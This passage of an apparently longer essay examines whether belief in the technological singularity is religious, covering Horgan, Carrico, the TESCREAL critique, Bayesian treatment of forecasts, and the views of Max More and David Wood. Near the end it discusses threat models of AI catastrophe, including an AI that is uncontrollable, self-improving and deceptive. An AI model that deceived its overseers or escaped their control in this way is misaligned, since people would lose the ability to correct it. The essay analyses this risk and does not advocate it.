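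Zimmerman reads the singularity as a new chapter in the history of theosis, the Christian teaching that human beings can become like God. Paul hoped for it, and Martin Luther wrote that God becomes man so that man should become God. Both held that it comes through grace, which people can't earn or produce. Hegel, who had studied theology, turned it into a process within history, in which God becomes fully conscious through humanity. Kurzweil extends the process to minds that he expects to surpass humanity and wake up the universe. Zimmerman thinks that orthodox Christians can't accept this attempt to reach up to God, though he adds that theologians would have to reconsider if it began to succeed.

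In Hegel's version, history works through people whether or not they understand what they are doing, which would suit a passive believer, but Zimmerman worries more about active ones. Hegel excused great historical figures who "trample down many an innocent flower" in pursuit of their goals, and Zimmerman asks whether people who believe they serve the destiny of the cosmos will excuse themselves in the same way. He also asks whether the wish to leave the body behind takes effort away from repairing the planet. He does not present success as certain, because climate change or another disaster might first destroy humanity and, with it, perhaps the only chance of a conscious universe. That risk gives believers a reason to protect the planet as well as to build machines.

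In *Apotheosis and Perpetual Progress*, a later talk that the Mormon Transhumanist Association published, More said that twenty years earlier he would probably have wanted to keep religion out of transhumanism, but that he now preferred religious people to include transhumanist ideas in their thinking. He pointed out that the division between reason and faith does not match the one between secular and religious people, because some believers argue from evidence and some unbelievers accept claims about the world on faith.

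Max More still discouraged both believers and unbelievers from talking about gods. "Maybe God is too limited an idea," he said, since people formed it by magnifying the abilities they already had. He preferred what he called perpetual progress, in which people keep improving and revise their idea of perfection as they go. Someone who holds that view expects no final state, and so no equivalent of the Christian last day.

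## John Horgan, Dale Carrico and whether a religious pattern discredits a forecast

Max More came to welcome religious people who borrow transhumanist ideas, but most people who call belief in the singularity religious mean that nobody should take it seriously. In *dude you broke the future* (2018), the British novelist Charles Stross wrote that "if it looks like a religion it's probably a religion". He also doubted the singularity for a separate reason: he saw little evidence of human-like, self-directed AI. He thought engineers were making self-optimising tools that resemble human intelligence no more than a Boeing 737 resembles a seagull. New machines could prove him wrong about AI without making the belief look any less like a religion.

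### Where "rapture of the nerds" came from

Writers usually credit the phrase to Ken MacLeod, a Scottish science fiction novelist. According to the SF Encyclopedia, a character in his novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) speaks of "the Rapture for nerds". She is mocking the Outwarders, people who have left ordinary human life behind to become something greater. Shalizi (1999) quoted the joke in a review, *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*. People who repeat the joke seldom mention that in the novel the Outwarders turn out to be right and do become something greater.

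MacLeod may not have invented the phrase. When Doctorow and Stross answered readers' questions online about their comic novel *The Rapture of the Nerds*, Stross said that MacLeod had picked it up elsewhere, but Stross could not remember where (*Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross*, 2012). Forste had made the same joke on the Extropians' list in 1996, two years before MacLeod's novel. Doctorow said in a note on the pair's earlier stories that they had "nicked" their title from MacLeod (*Argosy Magazine (with Charlie Stross)*, 2004).

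Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross used the joke as the title of their novel *The Rapture of the Nerds*, but Doctorow said that parts of the singularity story excited him as much as they excited its keenest promoters, and Stross called himself "a skeptic, not a hater". In an essay on Kurzweil that the Lifeboat Foundation hosts, Doctorow wrote that he still did not know whether the singularity was a spiritual or a technological belief system. Another novelist, Rudy Rucker, disliked the phrase. In Gizmodo's *Kiss My Singularity Says Author Rudy Rucker*, he calls it "a defensive move" that dismisses believers as maladjusted.

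### Horgan's charge in 2008

The science journalist John Horgan made the joke a serious accusation in a 2008 special report in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. He admitted that at 54, with grey hair and a bad knee, he "would love to believe" that the singularity was coming soon. But he concluded that it was "a religious rather than a scientific vision", and quoted MacLeod. He found the longing for transcendence understandable, given terrorism, poverty, climate change and AIDS, but he wanted engineers and scientists to work on those problems instead of indulging in "escapist, pseudoscientific fantasies". The magazine had mostly chosen contributors who had not taken sides in public, though it titled its own editorial *Waiting for the Rapture*.

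Horgan challenged the science behind the predictions before he called the vision religious. In his article *The consciousness conundrum* (2008), he reported that specialists in real brains found the predictions naive. The Nobel laureate Gerald Edelman, for example, told him that each brain is unique and constantly changes with experience. IEET's *Is The Singularity A Religious Doctrine?* summarises the rest of his argument. Nobody has cracked the neural code, the rules by which signals between brain cells become perceptions and thoughts. If each mind is as irreducible as it appears, copying one into a computer would be exceedingly difficult. Horgan made his case in the right order, because a critic has to show that a belief is unfounded before explaining why people hold it anyway.

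Horgan's argument about the brain is a strong objection to uploading and to Kurzweil's plan to build AI by working out how the brain operates, but a weak one to superintelligence. Developers built the AI systems of the 2020s without deciphering the neural code.

The charge of distraction has a different weakness, which is that it depends on the forecast being false. If machines will soon be able to solve hard problems in medicine and energy, building them is one way to work on those problems, not an escape from them. Horgan also gave no estimate of how many engineers the singularity had drawn away from other work, and in 2008 there were probably few.

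### What Horgan changed after ChatGPT

In 2008 Horgan also debated Kurzweil at the Singularity Summit in San Jose, where he was the "token skeptic". He reminded the audience that science had made little progress against cancer and schizophrenia. He also said he had once become a god-like cosmic computer during a drug trip and had not enjoyed it. A year later, in an essay that Scientific American quotes, he wrote that the last thing humanity needed was "an apocalyptic cult masquerading as science".

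Seventeen years after the debate, Horgan (2025) wrote in *The Singularity Cult* that he used to find the cult funny but that it now scared him. One reason was ChatGPT, which had caught him by surprise. He expected the AI bubble to burst, but he thought the technology would stay and was already changing the culture. The other reason was Donald Trump, who was cutting regulation of AI. Some of the world's richest men had adopted versions of the singularity and grown close to him.

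Horgan's explanation of the belief changed too. In 2008 he stressed the longing to escape death and danger. By 2025, after reading Adam Becker, he saw the movement as a "mutant manifestation of tech-fueled capitalism", whose leaders want more money, power, territory and life. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said that climate change will not be particularly difficult to address once a really powerful superintelligence exists. Horgan replied that AI was making climate change worse by using vast amounts of energy, and that it was also replacing workers, helping governments watch people and feeding an arms race.

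These complaints can hold even if the forecast is true. A data centre pollutes whether or not it produces a superintelligence, and people can object to a billionaire's influence over government even if he is right about machines. Horgan's 2025 case is therefore stronger than his 2008 charge of escapism.

Horgan also stood by his old charge, repeating his sentence about escapist fantasies. He wrote that there had been no breakthroughs against cancer or mental illness since 2008, and that nobody had explained how brains make minds. He is too harsh about cancer, since immune therapies introduced after 2011 have greatly lengthened the lives of many people with advanced melanoma. His surprise at ChatGPT is more awkward for him. He had learned something about the singularity's believers by classing it as a religion, but that hadn't helped him predict what language models would be able to do.

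### Dale Carrico's three superlatives

Dale Carrico, a teacher of rhetoric who wrote the blog Amor Mundi, made a more political argument in *A Superlative Schema* (2007), published the year before Horgan's article. He started from an old theological problem. Believers say God knows everything, can do anything and is perfectly good, but theologians have struggled to reconcile the three. A God who knows in advance everything that will happen seems unable to do otherwise, and a God who is both good and all-powerful should not permit suffering.

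Carrico thought futurists had scaled these attributes down until they sounded possible, much as a child pictures God as an old man with a long beard. Each scaled-down attribute also has a counterpart in ordinary public life.

| Attribute of God | The futurist's promise | The ordinary work it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing everything | Superintelligence | Science and other ways of testing beliefs together |
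| Being able to do anything | Greatly increased powers, above all superlongevity | Healthcare that people consent to, and public health policy |
| Being perfectly good | Superabundance | Public investment, private enterprise and the general welfare |

In Carrico's view, the promise gets its emotional force from the first column and all its real meaning from the third. Medicine can lengthen lives, for example, but only through research that somebody pays for, trials that patients agree to and rules about who gets treated. People disagree about all three and have to settle them politically. Someone who talks about the end of ageing can skip these disagreements, because in the promised future everyone is healthy and nobody has to make such choices.

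The difficulty is clearest in the promise of superabundance. If machines tripled what a town produces but one family owned them all, nobody else would necessarily be richer, and the town would still have to decide about taxes, wages and ownership. Carrico rejects the promise, arguing that people "will never transcend our need of one another", however powerful their tools become.

Carrico said that his critique was not ultimately about technology. He wanted people to use technology to deepen democracy and democracy to make sure that technology benefits everyone, and he told readers that they did not have to join "a marginal Robot Cult" to take part. Almost twenty years later, Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, describes similar promises that technology will mend a broken world, extend the life of the body and free the mind from it. Carrico's critique gives a reason to doubt that a superintelligence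 would spare people the trouble of governing themselves, but not that engineers can build one.

### The argument on Carrico's blog

Transhumanists answered in the comments. One asked Carrico to suppose that today's five-year-olds had a substantial chance of living a thousand healthy years and fifty-year-olds had none. The commenter suggested that this would be a reason to put more effort into preventing deaths among children. Carrico said that he had nothing against models and foresight, but he wanted several scenarios, not one, and he wanted them to start from the present and the differing interests of people alive now.

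His caution is understandable because a 5% chance of a thousand extra years is worth fifty years on average, more than a fifty-year-old can normally expect to have left. A small and very uncertain probability can therefore outweigh everything known about the patients. The commenter was right that such a forecast is relevant to practical choices, which is why it matters so much where the 5% comes from.

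A commenter called "Utilitarian" responded to the critique in ten points on Carrico's blog. Utilitarian agreed that literal immortality and an economy without scarcity were radically unlikely, that enthusiasts for molecular manufacturing paid too little attention to politics, and that some AI researchers in the movement had for years made extreme claims about what they would soon achieve. But Utilitarian thought that part of the critique merely expressed Carrico's political preferences, and rejected the argument from religion. People take both homeopathic remedies and antibiotics because they want to get well, Utilitarian argued, but only antibiotics kill bacteria. Utilitarian added that the comparison with religion would also fit socialism, environmentalism and the animal welfare movement, and concluded that "analysis of substance seems unavoidable."

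Another commenter, "jimf", replied that impartial analysis was not happening inside the movement "because of the cultism". He quoted a definition of a cult as a group that considers its leader infallible and lets nobody challenge them. Utilitarian listed Kurzweil, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Sandberg, Moravec and others, and said nobody could pick out a single guru among people who criticised one another so much. This is a good answer to the definition, but it does not fully answer the worry about impartiality, because people who disagree about almost everything can still share an assumption that none of them examines.

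jimf recalled a man in the Singularity Institute's circle who had posted in 2004 that he had "almost destroyed the world last Christmas" by trying to write an AI, and said that nobody on the list had found this outrageous. He put the probability at "a fat zero". Utilitarian agreed that it was close to zero for a lone amateur but thought that a serious project with extraordinary talent was another matter, and asked what number jimf would put on the movement's other projections. jimf saw no point in a number, which would only give "a false sense of precision and certainty". They could not settle how to act under uncertainty either. jimf cited Bertrand Russell's principle that if a mistake would be disastrous, people should act only on what is probably true. Utilitarian answered that this would rule out almost all political activity, since one person's chance of changing a policy is nearer to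 0.00001 than to 0.51.

### The TESCREAL argument

In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres extended the criticism to a family of movements they called TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists hope to spread intelligence through the universe. The rationalists here are an online community that studies how to reason well. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the far future.

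In *The TESCREAL bundle*, published in 2024, Gebru and Torres argue that these movements overlap in membership and ideas, and descend from twentieth-century eugenics. They say that because the movements promise utopia or threaten extinction, supporters can justify almost any expense or present harm. They object in particular to systems with no defined purpose, which they call inherently unsafe, and to neglecting people whom biased software already harms. They treat AI's enthusiasts and those who fear it will kill everyone as two sides of the same movement, and Gebru has described the quarrel between them as a "secular religion" that sells both utopia and apocalypse.

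Critics have mostly attacked the grouping. Ozy Brennan argued in the magazine *Asterisk* that Gebru and Torres treat different philosophies as a single movement and take thought experiments out of context. Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist, though the grouping implied he was great friends with them. The philosopher Seth Lazar called the concept highly polemical and said it ignores many other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder". James Hughes, who had himself compared believers in the singularity with millennialists, and Eli Sennesh called TESCREAL a left-wing conspiracy theory that combines philosophies with incompatible principles.

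Gebru and Torres are right that many of the same people appear in several of these movements. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both active among the transhumanists of the 1990s and later influenced rationalists and longtermists. The argument about stakes is also sound, and the sum about five-year-olds is a small example of it. But among people who fear AI, the claim that both sides justify building it fits only those who call superintelligence inevitable and conclude that they must build it first. Yudkowsky also fears AI, but he wants governments to stop everyone from building superintelligence.

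The link with eugenics is also a limited objection. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also introduced the statistical idea of correlation, but using correlation does not make a scientist a eugenicist. If someone proposes to breed superior people, critics can object to the proposal itself, whoever thought of it first.

### How futurists replied

Kurzweil answers criticism like Horgan's by saying that he relies on data and that his critics wrongly picture progress as a straight line. This is the right sort of reply because anyone can check it. But his curve of computing power gives little support to the parts of his forecast that critics find most religious, the defeat of death and the awakening of the universe.

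In the 2011 post *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?*, a pseudonymous believer called Singularity Utopia argued more simply that the singularity is the opposite of religion, because religious people have faith in supernatural powers while believers in the singularity have confidence in human ability. This separates belief in the singularity from belief in the Rapture, but not from every religious belief, since many postmillennial Christians also expected human effort to build the better world.

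The futurist George Dvorsky was annoyed when an article in *Popular Science* called the singularity a faith-based initiative inspired by science fiction. He challenged Ramez Naam, a novelist the article had called a sceptic, to a debate. In *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, however, the two agreed that machines more intelligent than people are possible. Naam objected to the word "singularity" because he saw no reason why a machine twice as clever as a person should lead to infinite growth. He also thought the word had a "quasi-religious or eschatological" aura and encouraged magical reasoning. He said that when people worried about their health, the climate or poverty, someone would tell them that the singularity would take care of it. Altman's remark about climate change has the same form.

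Dvorsky answered that nobody was claiming a jump to infinity, only a rise to something very high in a fairly short time. Naam doubted even that. Like Thorstad, he thought that exponentially more computing power often brings only steady progress, and he pointed out that corporations, which he regarded as a kind of superhuman intelligence, had not improved themselves explosively. Dvorsky stayed undecided about the speed but agreed to replace the word "singularity" with more specific terms, such as "Machine Intelligence Explosion". They spent the rest of the debate on autonomous weapons, computer worms and engineered viruses. Their disagreement about machines did not depend on the religious-sounding word, since it remained the same after they agreed to drop it.

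Steven Kaas called his essay "Rapture of the Nerds, Not". In an online discussion of this and related essays, one reader wrote that if the singularity is a religion, it is the only one "with a plausible mechanism of action". Another pointed out that religion includes practices as well as beliefs, such as worship, rites of passage and the teaching of children. Few believers in the singularity have similar practices. A Facebook group called Singularity 2045 came closest, by asking members to send a message about the singularity to friends or strangers at 20:45 on the first day of every month. One participant in the discussion was less troubled by such people than by those who said "The Singularity is my retirement plan", who fit More's description of passive believers.

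In another online exchange, a transhumanist argued that forecasts of a transformed future may be superficially religious but are not essentially so. In this writer's sense, a claim is essentially religious if its defenders protect it from the ordinary rules of evidence. The example was Carl Sagan's story of a man who says there is a dragon in his garage. When visitors ask to see it, he says it is invisible. When they suggest spreading flour to catch its footprints, he says it floats. The dragon looks nothing like the Last Judgment, but the man defends it as people defend an article of faith. Mobile phones, by contrast, work, even though they would have looked like magic a few centuries ago.

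An opponent asked whether the theologians who spent centuries trying to prove God's existence from reason and evidence were not religious. They plainly were, so the objection succeeds against the definition. The transhumanist fell back on the more important point that the quality of an argument does not depend on what its conclusion resembles. The dragon is still a good test of whether a believer treats the singularity as a forecast. He does if he says in advance which results would change his mind, rather than explaining away every missed date.

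### Three ways to argue from the resemblance

The crudest way to use the religious pattern against the forecast is to say that the belief came from religion and is therefore false. Philosophers call this the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging whether a claim is true by where it came from. The Extropians argued about the idea's religious origins in 1996. A member who signed as Lyle happily traced the singularity to the Bible and pointed out that Newton, Leibniz and Euler had all been serious Christians. Yudkowsky denied any debt to "the tradition of the Apocalypse" and said that his view came from his experience of trying to follow minds cleverer than his own. But in 2008 he traced at least his confidence in a good outcome to his childhood faith, so people can be wrong about the origins of their own beliefs.

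Another member, Hara Ra, replaced the word "Powers", Yudkowsky's name for superhuman minds, with "God" in one of his messages and found that the discussion became theology. But this kind of substitution can make almost any text read like theology, including a leaflet about an operation if "God" replaces "the surgeon".

A more careful critic says that wishful belief is poor evidence, which is true and does not commit the fallacy. A man who badly wants his lottery ticket to win will be hopeful whatever the numbers are, so his hope is no evidence about them. Wishes can also affect which facts people report. If someone tosses a fair coin twenty times and mentions only the ten heads, every report is accurate, but a listener will think the coin is biased. A believer's list of breakthroughs can mislead in the same way, and so can a sceptic's list of unsolved diseases.

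The critic's argument is a reason to give less weight to what believers say, but it doesn't make their belief evidence that they are wrong. It also fits some believers better than others. Wishful thinking might explain Kurzweil's hope of living for ever, but it doesn't explain well why Yudkowsky expects everyone to die. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, a sceptic who feared that human idiocy would wreck the planet before a singularity could happen, admitted that emotion and experience influenced his views as much as Kurzweil's. He thought that everyone had a duty to give reasons that others could refute.

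The most serious argument is about base rates, meaning how often predictions of a certain kind have come true. Singularity Weblog's *Irrational Certainty* (2011) takes the example of Harold Camping, an American preacher who announced that true Christians would rise to heaven on 21 May 2011 and that the world would end that October. Nothing happened that day, just as nothing had happened on many earlier predicted dates. Laplace suggested that after *n* failures and no successes, we should put the chance of success next time at 1/(*n* + 2). If 200 prophets had named a date and all had been wrong, the next would have a 1 in 202 chance of being right, or about 0.5%.

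It is hard to decide which predictions to count. Camping calculated his date from the Bible, so there was no mechanism to inspect. Forecasts about what machines will do have a different record. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997, almost thirty years late. If the singularity belongs with predictions of the end of the world, its chances are tiny, but a sceptic should mainly distrust the date if it is more like the chess forecast.

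The record is even less useful for predictions of extinction. Only survivors can count past prophecies, so they will find that every prophecy of extinction failed, whether the danger was small or large. Predictions of paradise do not have this problem, because people would still be there to notice if one came true.

### An illustrative calculation

Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century minister, worked out how to combine such considerations. His friend Richard Price, also a minister, published the result after Bayes died, partly because he thought it could help prove the existence of God. Atheists use the theorem too, despite that motive. Under the theorem, evidence should change the probability of a claim only if the evidence is more or less likely when the claim is true than when it is false.

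Suppose the claim that superintelligence will transform the world by 2045 is true in 200 of 1,000 possible worlds that look alike so far. Suppose also that believers are wildly enthusiastic in 90% of the worlds where it is true and in 90% of those where it is false, because they want it to be true either way. These counts and percentages are invented.

In 2026 AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics and did a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. Suppose such results would have a 60% chance of appearing if the claim is true but only a 20% chance if it is false.

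| Worlds that remain | Claim true | Claim false | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Those with enthusiastic believers | 180 | 720 | 20% |
| Those that also have the AI results of 2026 | 108 | 144 | 43% |

The enthusiasm removes the same fraction of worlds from each column, so it doesn't change the odds. The machines' results triple them. Someone who thinks these results would be nearly as common without a singularity, say in 50% of the worlds where the claim is false, ends with a probability of 23% instead of 43%. People who disagree about the forecast should therefore argue about that 50% figure, not about anyone's longing for heaven. The figure depends on matters such as diminishing returns and bottlenecks.

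A resemblance to religion could also count as evidence against a forecast, if it is more common among false forecasts than true ones. If 80% of false forecasts of great change have a religious pattern but only 40% of true ones do, the starting probability of 20% falls to 11%, and the results of 2026 then raise it to 27%. But few forecasts on this scale have come true, so nobody has a good way to estimate the 40%. A critic who already chose a low starting probability because of the failures of Camping and his predecessors would also be counting those failures twice by lowering it again for the religious pattern.

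The assumption about enthusiasm needs one correction. Enthusiasts can help bring about superintelligence by paying for computers, whereas no amount of excitement could have made Camping's prediction come true. If the billionaires who worry Horgan spend their money on AI, enthusiasm will be somewhat more common in worlds where superintelligence arrives. If the chance of seeing enthusiasm is 90% in those worlds and 75% in the others, seeing it raises the probability of superintelligence from 20% to 23%.

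## Futurists who keep the singularity and drop the inevitability

If enthusiasts can make superintelligence more likely by funding it, its arrival depends partly on what people decide. Some futurists accept this and still expect machines far more intelligent than people. Max More argues that ordinary institutions will slow the change down. David Wood, who runs the discussion group London Futurists, wants people to steer it. The podcaster Nikola Danaylov rejects the idea that technology has a fixed course.

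### More's reply to Don Ihde

In 2008 the philosopher Don Ihde accused transhumanists of serving four idols: Paradise, Intelligent Design, the Cyborg and Prediction. He borrowed the word "idols" from Francis Bacon, who used it in 1620 for habits of mind that lead people astray. Ihde complained that hype about technology had become "the current code for magic", because people imagined getting what they wanted without trade-offs or side effects.

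More answered Ihde in *H+: True Transhumanism*, published on the website Metanexus in 2009. He thought Ihde was attacking views that few or no transhumanists held. He said that transhumanists want continual improvement, not paradise, and that they try to shape better futures rather than predict specific ones. He had coined "extropia" as an alternative to "utopia", for a goal that people keep moving towards but never reach.

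More made one exception. He wrote that some Singularitarians may be prone to "a kind of magical thinking", since they expect greater-than-human intelligence to transform the world almost instantly. He added that even they were acutely aware of the dangers. But the exception conflicts with his definition one paragraph earlier, where he said that nobody could reasonably call a technology magical thinking unless it was physically impossible. A superintelligence that remade the world in a week might break no law of physics. More's real objection was that such a story leaves out the money, the cooperation and the slow physical work, and this omission is very close to what Ihde meant by magic.

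More's argument about prediction was stronger. Ihde had cited a survey of 1,500 technological predictions made between 1890 and 1940, of which fewer than a third worked out well, and joked that a coin toss would have done better. More replied that a coin has only two sides, while a technology can develop in innumerable ways. In a race with ten equally matched horses, a tipster who picks the winner a third of the time does more than three times as well as chance, but he is still wrong two times out of three, so it would be unwise to risk much on any one of his tips.

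Max More wanted forecasters to match their methods to their uncertainty. If only one outcome is possible, a business can calculate what an investment is worth. If there are several distinct possibilities, it can plan for each. If the outcomes form a continuous range, it needs to model how the whole system behaves. When the range has no clear limits, people can only look for analogies and choose plans that will hold up under surprises. Someone who arranges their savings and health around a singularity in 2045 is planning as if only one outcome were possible, when the range of outcomes probably has no clear limits.

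He complained most that his colleagues were "overly technocentric". Many came from computing or the physical sciences, and he found too little social science even in Kurzweil's work.

### The brakes of 2025

More returned to this complaint in his newsletter, Extropic Thoughts. He published *Putting Brakes on the Singularity* in June 2025 and *The Non-Singular Singularity* that August, as the first two parts of a series.

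In the first essay he kept both of his objections from 1998 and still expected a Surge. He doubted that human-level AI would lead automatically to superintelligence, and he expected economic and social obstacles to slow its effects. His list of obstacles was now longer. Companies have to replace old equipment and ways of working, as they did when they adopted electricity and personal computers. They also have to change what they reward, since salespeople won't enter their best leads in a shared system if they expect colleagues to steal them. Countries regulate AI differently, which makes it harder to spread a product everywhere. And people may distrust the technology or dislike how it changes their habits.

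In the second essay, More separated accelerating change, the intelligence explosion and the prediction horizon, much as Yudkowsky had in 2007. In a line that a reader quoted in the comments on More's newsletter, he said it was important to discuss whether people can keep accelerating change while avoiding the other two. This is the clearest change since 1998, when he gave reasons for thinking an explosion unlikely. By 2025 he was also asking whether people could prevent one, which would make it partly a matter of choice.

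Another reader doubted that technological change was accelerating at all. The reader argued that radio, television, refrigerators and washing machines may have changed daily life more between 1925 and 1975 than computers and smartphones did in the next fifty years. The reader also gave totals for US productivity, which are the source of the yearly rates here.

| Period | Total growth in productivity | Average per year |
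|---|---|---|
| 1950 to 1985 | 110% | 2.1% |
| 1985 to 2020 | 79% | 1.7% |
| 1990 to 2005 | 39% | 2.2% |
| 2005 to 2020 | 21% | 1.3% |

The reader claimed that for any two consecutive periods of equal length since 1950, productivity growth was faster in the earlier one. This can't be right, because the figures imply growth of about 1.3% a year from 1985 to 1990 and an average of 2.2% over the next fifteen years, so at least one five-year period must have been faster than the one before it. But the figures do show that productivity has not followed anything like Kurzweil's curve.

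More, who apparently wrote a reply, agreed that there was no trend towards faster economic growth. He pointed out that many enthusiasts expect a sudden break rather than smooth exponential growth, and added that AI might change the trend, "but so far we have seen no sign". This is a fair account of the evidence, but decades of ordinary growth can't refute someone who expects a sudden break.

By 2026, More had become even more cautious. Giulio Prisco of the Turing Church, who had known him since the 1990s, published an interview with him on the *Turing Church podcast* on 2 May. In *A conversation with Max More*, Prisco recalls that he used to find the Extropians' timetables unrealistic, but that recent AI has made him far more optimistic. More, by contrast, doubted that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, would lead to superintelligence or solve ageing in the immediate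 future. He recommended "biostasis", his preferred word for freezing or otherwise preserving people after death, because medical breakthroughs might not come in time for his generation.

His advice on biostasis fits his 2002 warning about the Passive Singularitarian. Someone who pays for preservation has at least considered that rescue may not come in their lifetime. His doubt about language models is harder to assess. He acknowledged that AI was already helping mathematicians with proofs, and later that year AI systems solved famous open problems. These results weaken his 1998 argument that machines would need fundamentally better ideas about intelligence before they could do much more than people. But a cure for ageing, unlike a proof, can't be checked without waiting for experiments.

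### David Wood's Singularity Shadow

More blames his colleagues' forecasts on a narrow education. In *The Singularity Shadow*, a chapter on the Transpolitica website, Wood describes seven of their faults. He calls these faults the Singularity Shadow because he thinks they hide an idea that deserves attention. In the table, AGI means artificial general intelligence.

| Wood's name for the fault | What enthusiasts do | Wood's objection |
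|---|---|---|
| Timescale determinism | Insist that AGI will arrive by a date such as 2045 | Software, wars and economic collapse can move the date in either direction |
| Outcome determinism | Assume that the result must be good, or must be bad | People can affect the result |
| Hyping | Promote one method, company or person as the way to AGI | People waste money, and critics come to distrust the whole field |
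| Risk complacency | Play down the dangers so that nobody slows the research | More people need to look for the dangers |
| Term overloading | Use "singularity" for exponential growth, life beyond biology or conscious machines | Listeners lose sight of superintelligence |
| Anti-regulation fundamentalism | Oppose all rules that might slow AI down | Rules made cars and milk safer and protected the ozone layer |
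| Preoccupation | Neglect nearer problems because superintelligence matters more | Those problems could kill millions, or wreck society before AGI arrives |

Two of the seven are forms of inevitability. Wood compares people who insist on a narrow range of dates to the interpreters of the Bible who expected a rapture in 1843, and whose followers suffered what Americans call the Great Disappointment. He prefers to give probabilities, suggesting about 10% for AGI by 2030 and about 50% by 2050. Progress since he wrote makes the first figure look low, but this doesn't undermine his argument, because he also warned that AGI might come considerably earlier than the popular dates.

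Wood thinks firm dates make people fatalistic when they should be trying to influence how AGI arrives. More had a similar worry in 2002, and Wood gives no more evidence for it. In Menon and Zhang's experiment, telling Americans that AI would take jobs sooner made little difference to what they wanted done about it.

Wood's second kind of determinism covers pessimists as well as optimists. Some optimists argue, as Yudkowsky did when he was young, that a supremely intelligent machine will automatically be supremely ethical. Wood doubts that there is one correct set of ethics. He also worries about an "immature superintelligence", already powerful but still full of design faults. In *An audacious singularity analogy* (2025), he concludes that making people aware of the dangers is necessary for a good future but not sufficient.

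Risk complacency is almost the reverse of passivity. The people Wood describes want the singularity as soon as possible because they hope it will cure the diseases of old age before they die. This may be rational from their own point of view, since an 85-year-old who will soon die without a cure has little to lose from a gamble that would be reckless for a child. Wood objects that they hide the risk from everyone else, who would have to take the same gamble.

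To explain preoccupation, Wood describes a 2020 cartoon by Graeme MacKay in which a wave labelled COVID-19 approaches, followed by a larger wave, Recession, and a still larger one, Climate Change. The blogger Alexander Kruel added two even bigger waves, for bioterrorism and artificial intelligence. Wood finds the picture thought-provoking but objects to the conclusion that people should ignore the smaller waves. He argues that a society struggling with war or disease is likely to build AGI badly, so work on the nearer problems also reduces the danger from AGI.

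### What critics do with the Shadow

Wood argues in *Denying the Singularity*, another Transpolitica chapter, that critics notice these faults and conclude they can ignore the whole subject, which he calls "a bad error of reasoning". He is right that an idea can be sound even if many of its supporters argue badly. He made the same complaint about the TESCREAL label in Mindplex's *Against Contractionism*, where he says a hostile reader can easily find someone in each movement who has said something despicable, and then blame everyone else in it.

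The Shadow includes famous advocates as well as obscure enthusiasts. In *taking back control of the singularity*, a post about Wood's book, the writer Calum Chace names Kurzweil's two best-known works as "prime examples" of dogmatic overconfidence and says this is why people joke about a rapture for nerds. An outsider with little time will naturally start with the most famous advocate. If that advocate claims too much, it is reasonable to become more suspicious of the field, but not to stop looking into it.

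Wood also looks for the critics' motives. He suggests that some fear humanity's extinction, or its fall to second place, and so welcome any argument that AI is overhyped or easy to switch off. Others may want to believe that the human mind is too special for a machine to match, perhaps because of a religious faith they no longer hold. Horgan explained believers by their motives too, and Wood's explanation has the same weakness, because a frightened critic may still be right. Wood says arguments have to stand up rationally whatever people feel, but in that chapter he dismisses the critics' arguments as "all flawed" without showing why.

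Sceptics can encourage complacency too, because people who are certain that the machines will never work have as little reason to prepare as people who are certain that they will save everyone. In *The most dangerous book about AI ever written* (2025), Wood accuses a sceptical book of encouraging readers to ignore the risks of coming AI systems.

### Does Wood still think it is inevitable?

Chace reports that Wood thinks nothing about the singularity is "pre-ordained". Wood's own definition is less open. In Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, he defines it as a "forthcoming" break in human history, which suggests that it will happen at some point. He writes that AIs more intelligent than people will set it off, that it will take perhaps a decade at most, and that nobody can foresee the outcome. Of the four claims people make when they call the singularity inevitable, Wood clearly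 rejects those about the date and the result. He also allows that wars, disease or economic collapse could set technology back, so his expectation that the singularity will arrive is at most conditional.

Wood differs from More over how much time people will have. In More's Surge, laws and organisations go on shaping the change for years. Wood thinks that once superintelligent AI exists, it will probably be too late, and "matters will be out of human hands". If he is right, people have to act now. To show how a small action can decide the outcome, he borrows an image from the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who wrote in 1873 about a rock balanced on a mountainside, where a tiny push decides which valley it falls into.

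Maxwell himself pointed out that nobody can predict the result at such a point. This is a difficulty for the image, because it is hard to know which way to push if the outcome is impossible to foresee. Bostrom raised much the same objection in 1998 to Vinge's "unknowable" future. Wood wants developers to watch for warning signs that a system is approaching AGI, and to build into it a basic commitment to people's good that later changes won't remove. Both proposals make sense only if some features of a future machine are predictable.

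### Adding or multiplying the risks

Wood and More disagreed openly about AI risk in June 2023. In *The rise of AI*, Wood (2023) praised More's article *Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity* and then raised three objections.

Wood thought More had left people only two choices, to stop developing advanced AI out of fear or to hurry towards its benefits. He compared the situation to that of travellers who see a beautiful valley across a dangerous river. They could turn back, or rush in and mock anyone who mentions alligators, but they could also look for a better place to cross and build a bridge. He added that people worried about AI are "emphatically" not saying that everyone is doomed unless all development stops. That is true of Wood's own circle, but Yudkowsky and Soares come very close to saying it.

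They also disagreed about how to calculate the risk. More, following the writer Rohit Krishnan, listed eight conditions that would all have to hold for AI to cause a catastrophe. The AI would have to be truly intelligent, agentic, able to act in the world, uncontrollable, unique, alien in its morality, self-improving and deceptive. More multiplied the probabilities and got a very small number. For example, if the conditions were independent and each had an even chance, the result would be one in 256. Wood replied that things could go wrong in many separate ways, so he wanted to add the probabilities of those failures. People might configure an AI badly or hack it, or several AIs might interact in ways that nobody expected.

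Each method is right for a different question. To find the chance of a single story, we multiply the chance of each step given the ones before it. These chances may be high, since an AI that improves itself and deceives people is also likely to be hard to control. At 80% for each step, the chance of all eight is about one in six. To find the chance that at least one of several stories happens, we add their chances and allow for overlap. More's list also contains steps that a catastrophe doesn't need, since an AI that people can't control is no safer when there are others like it.

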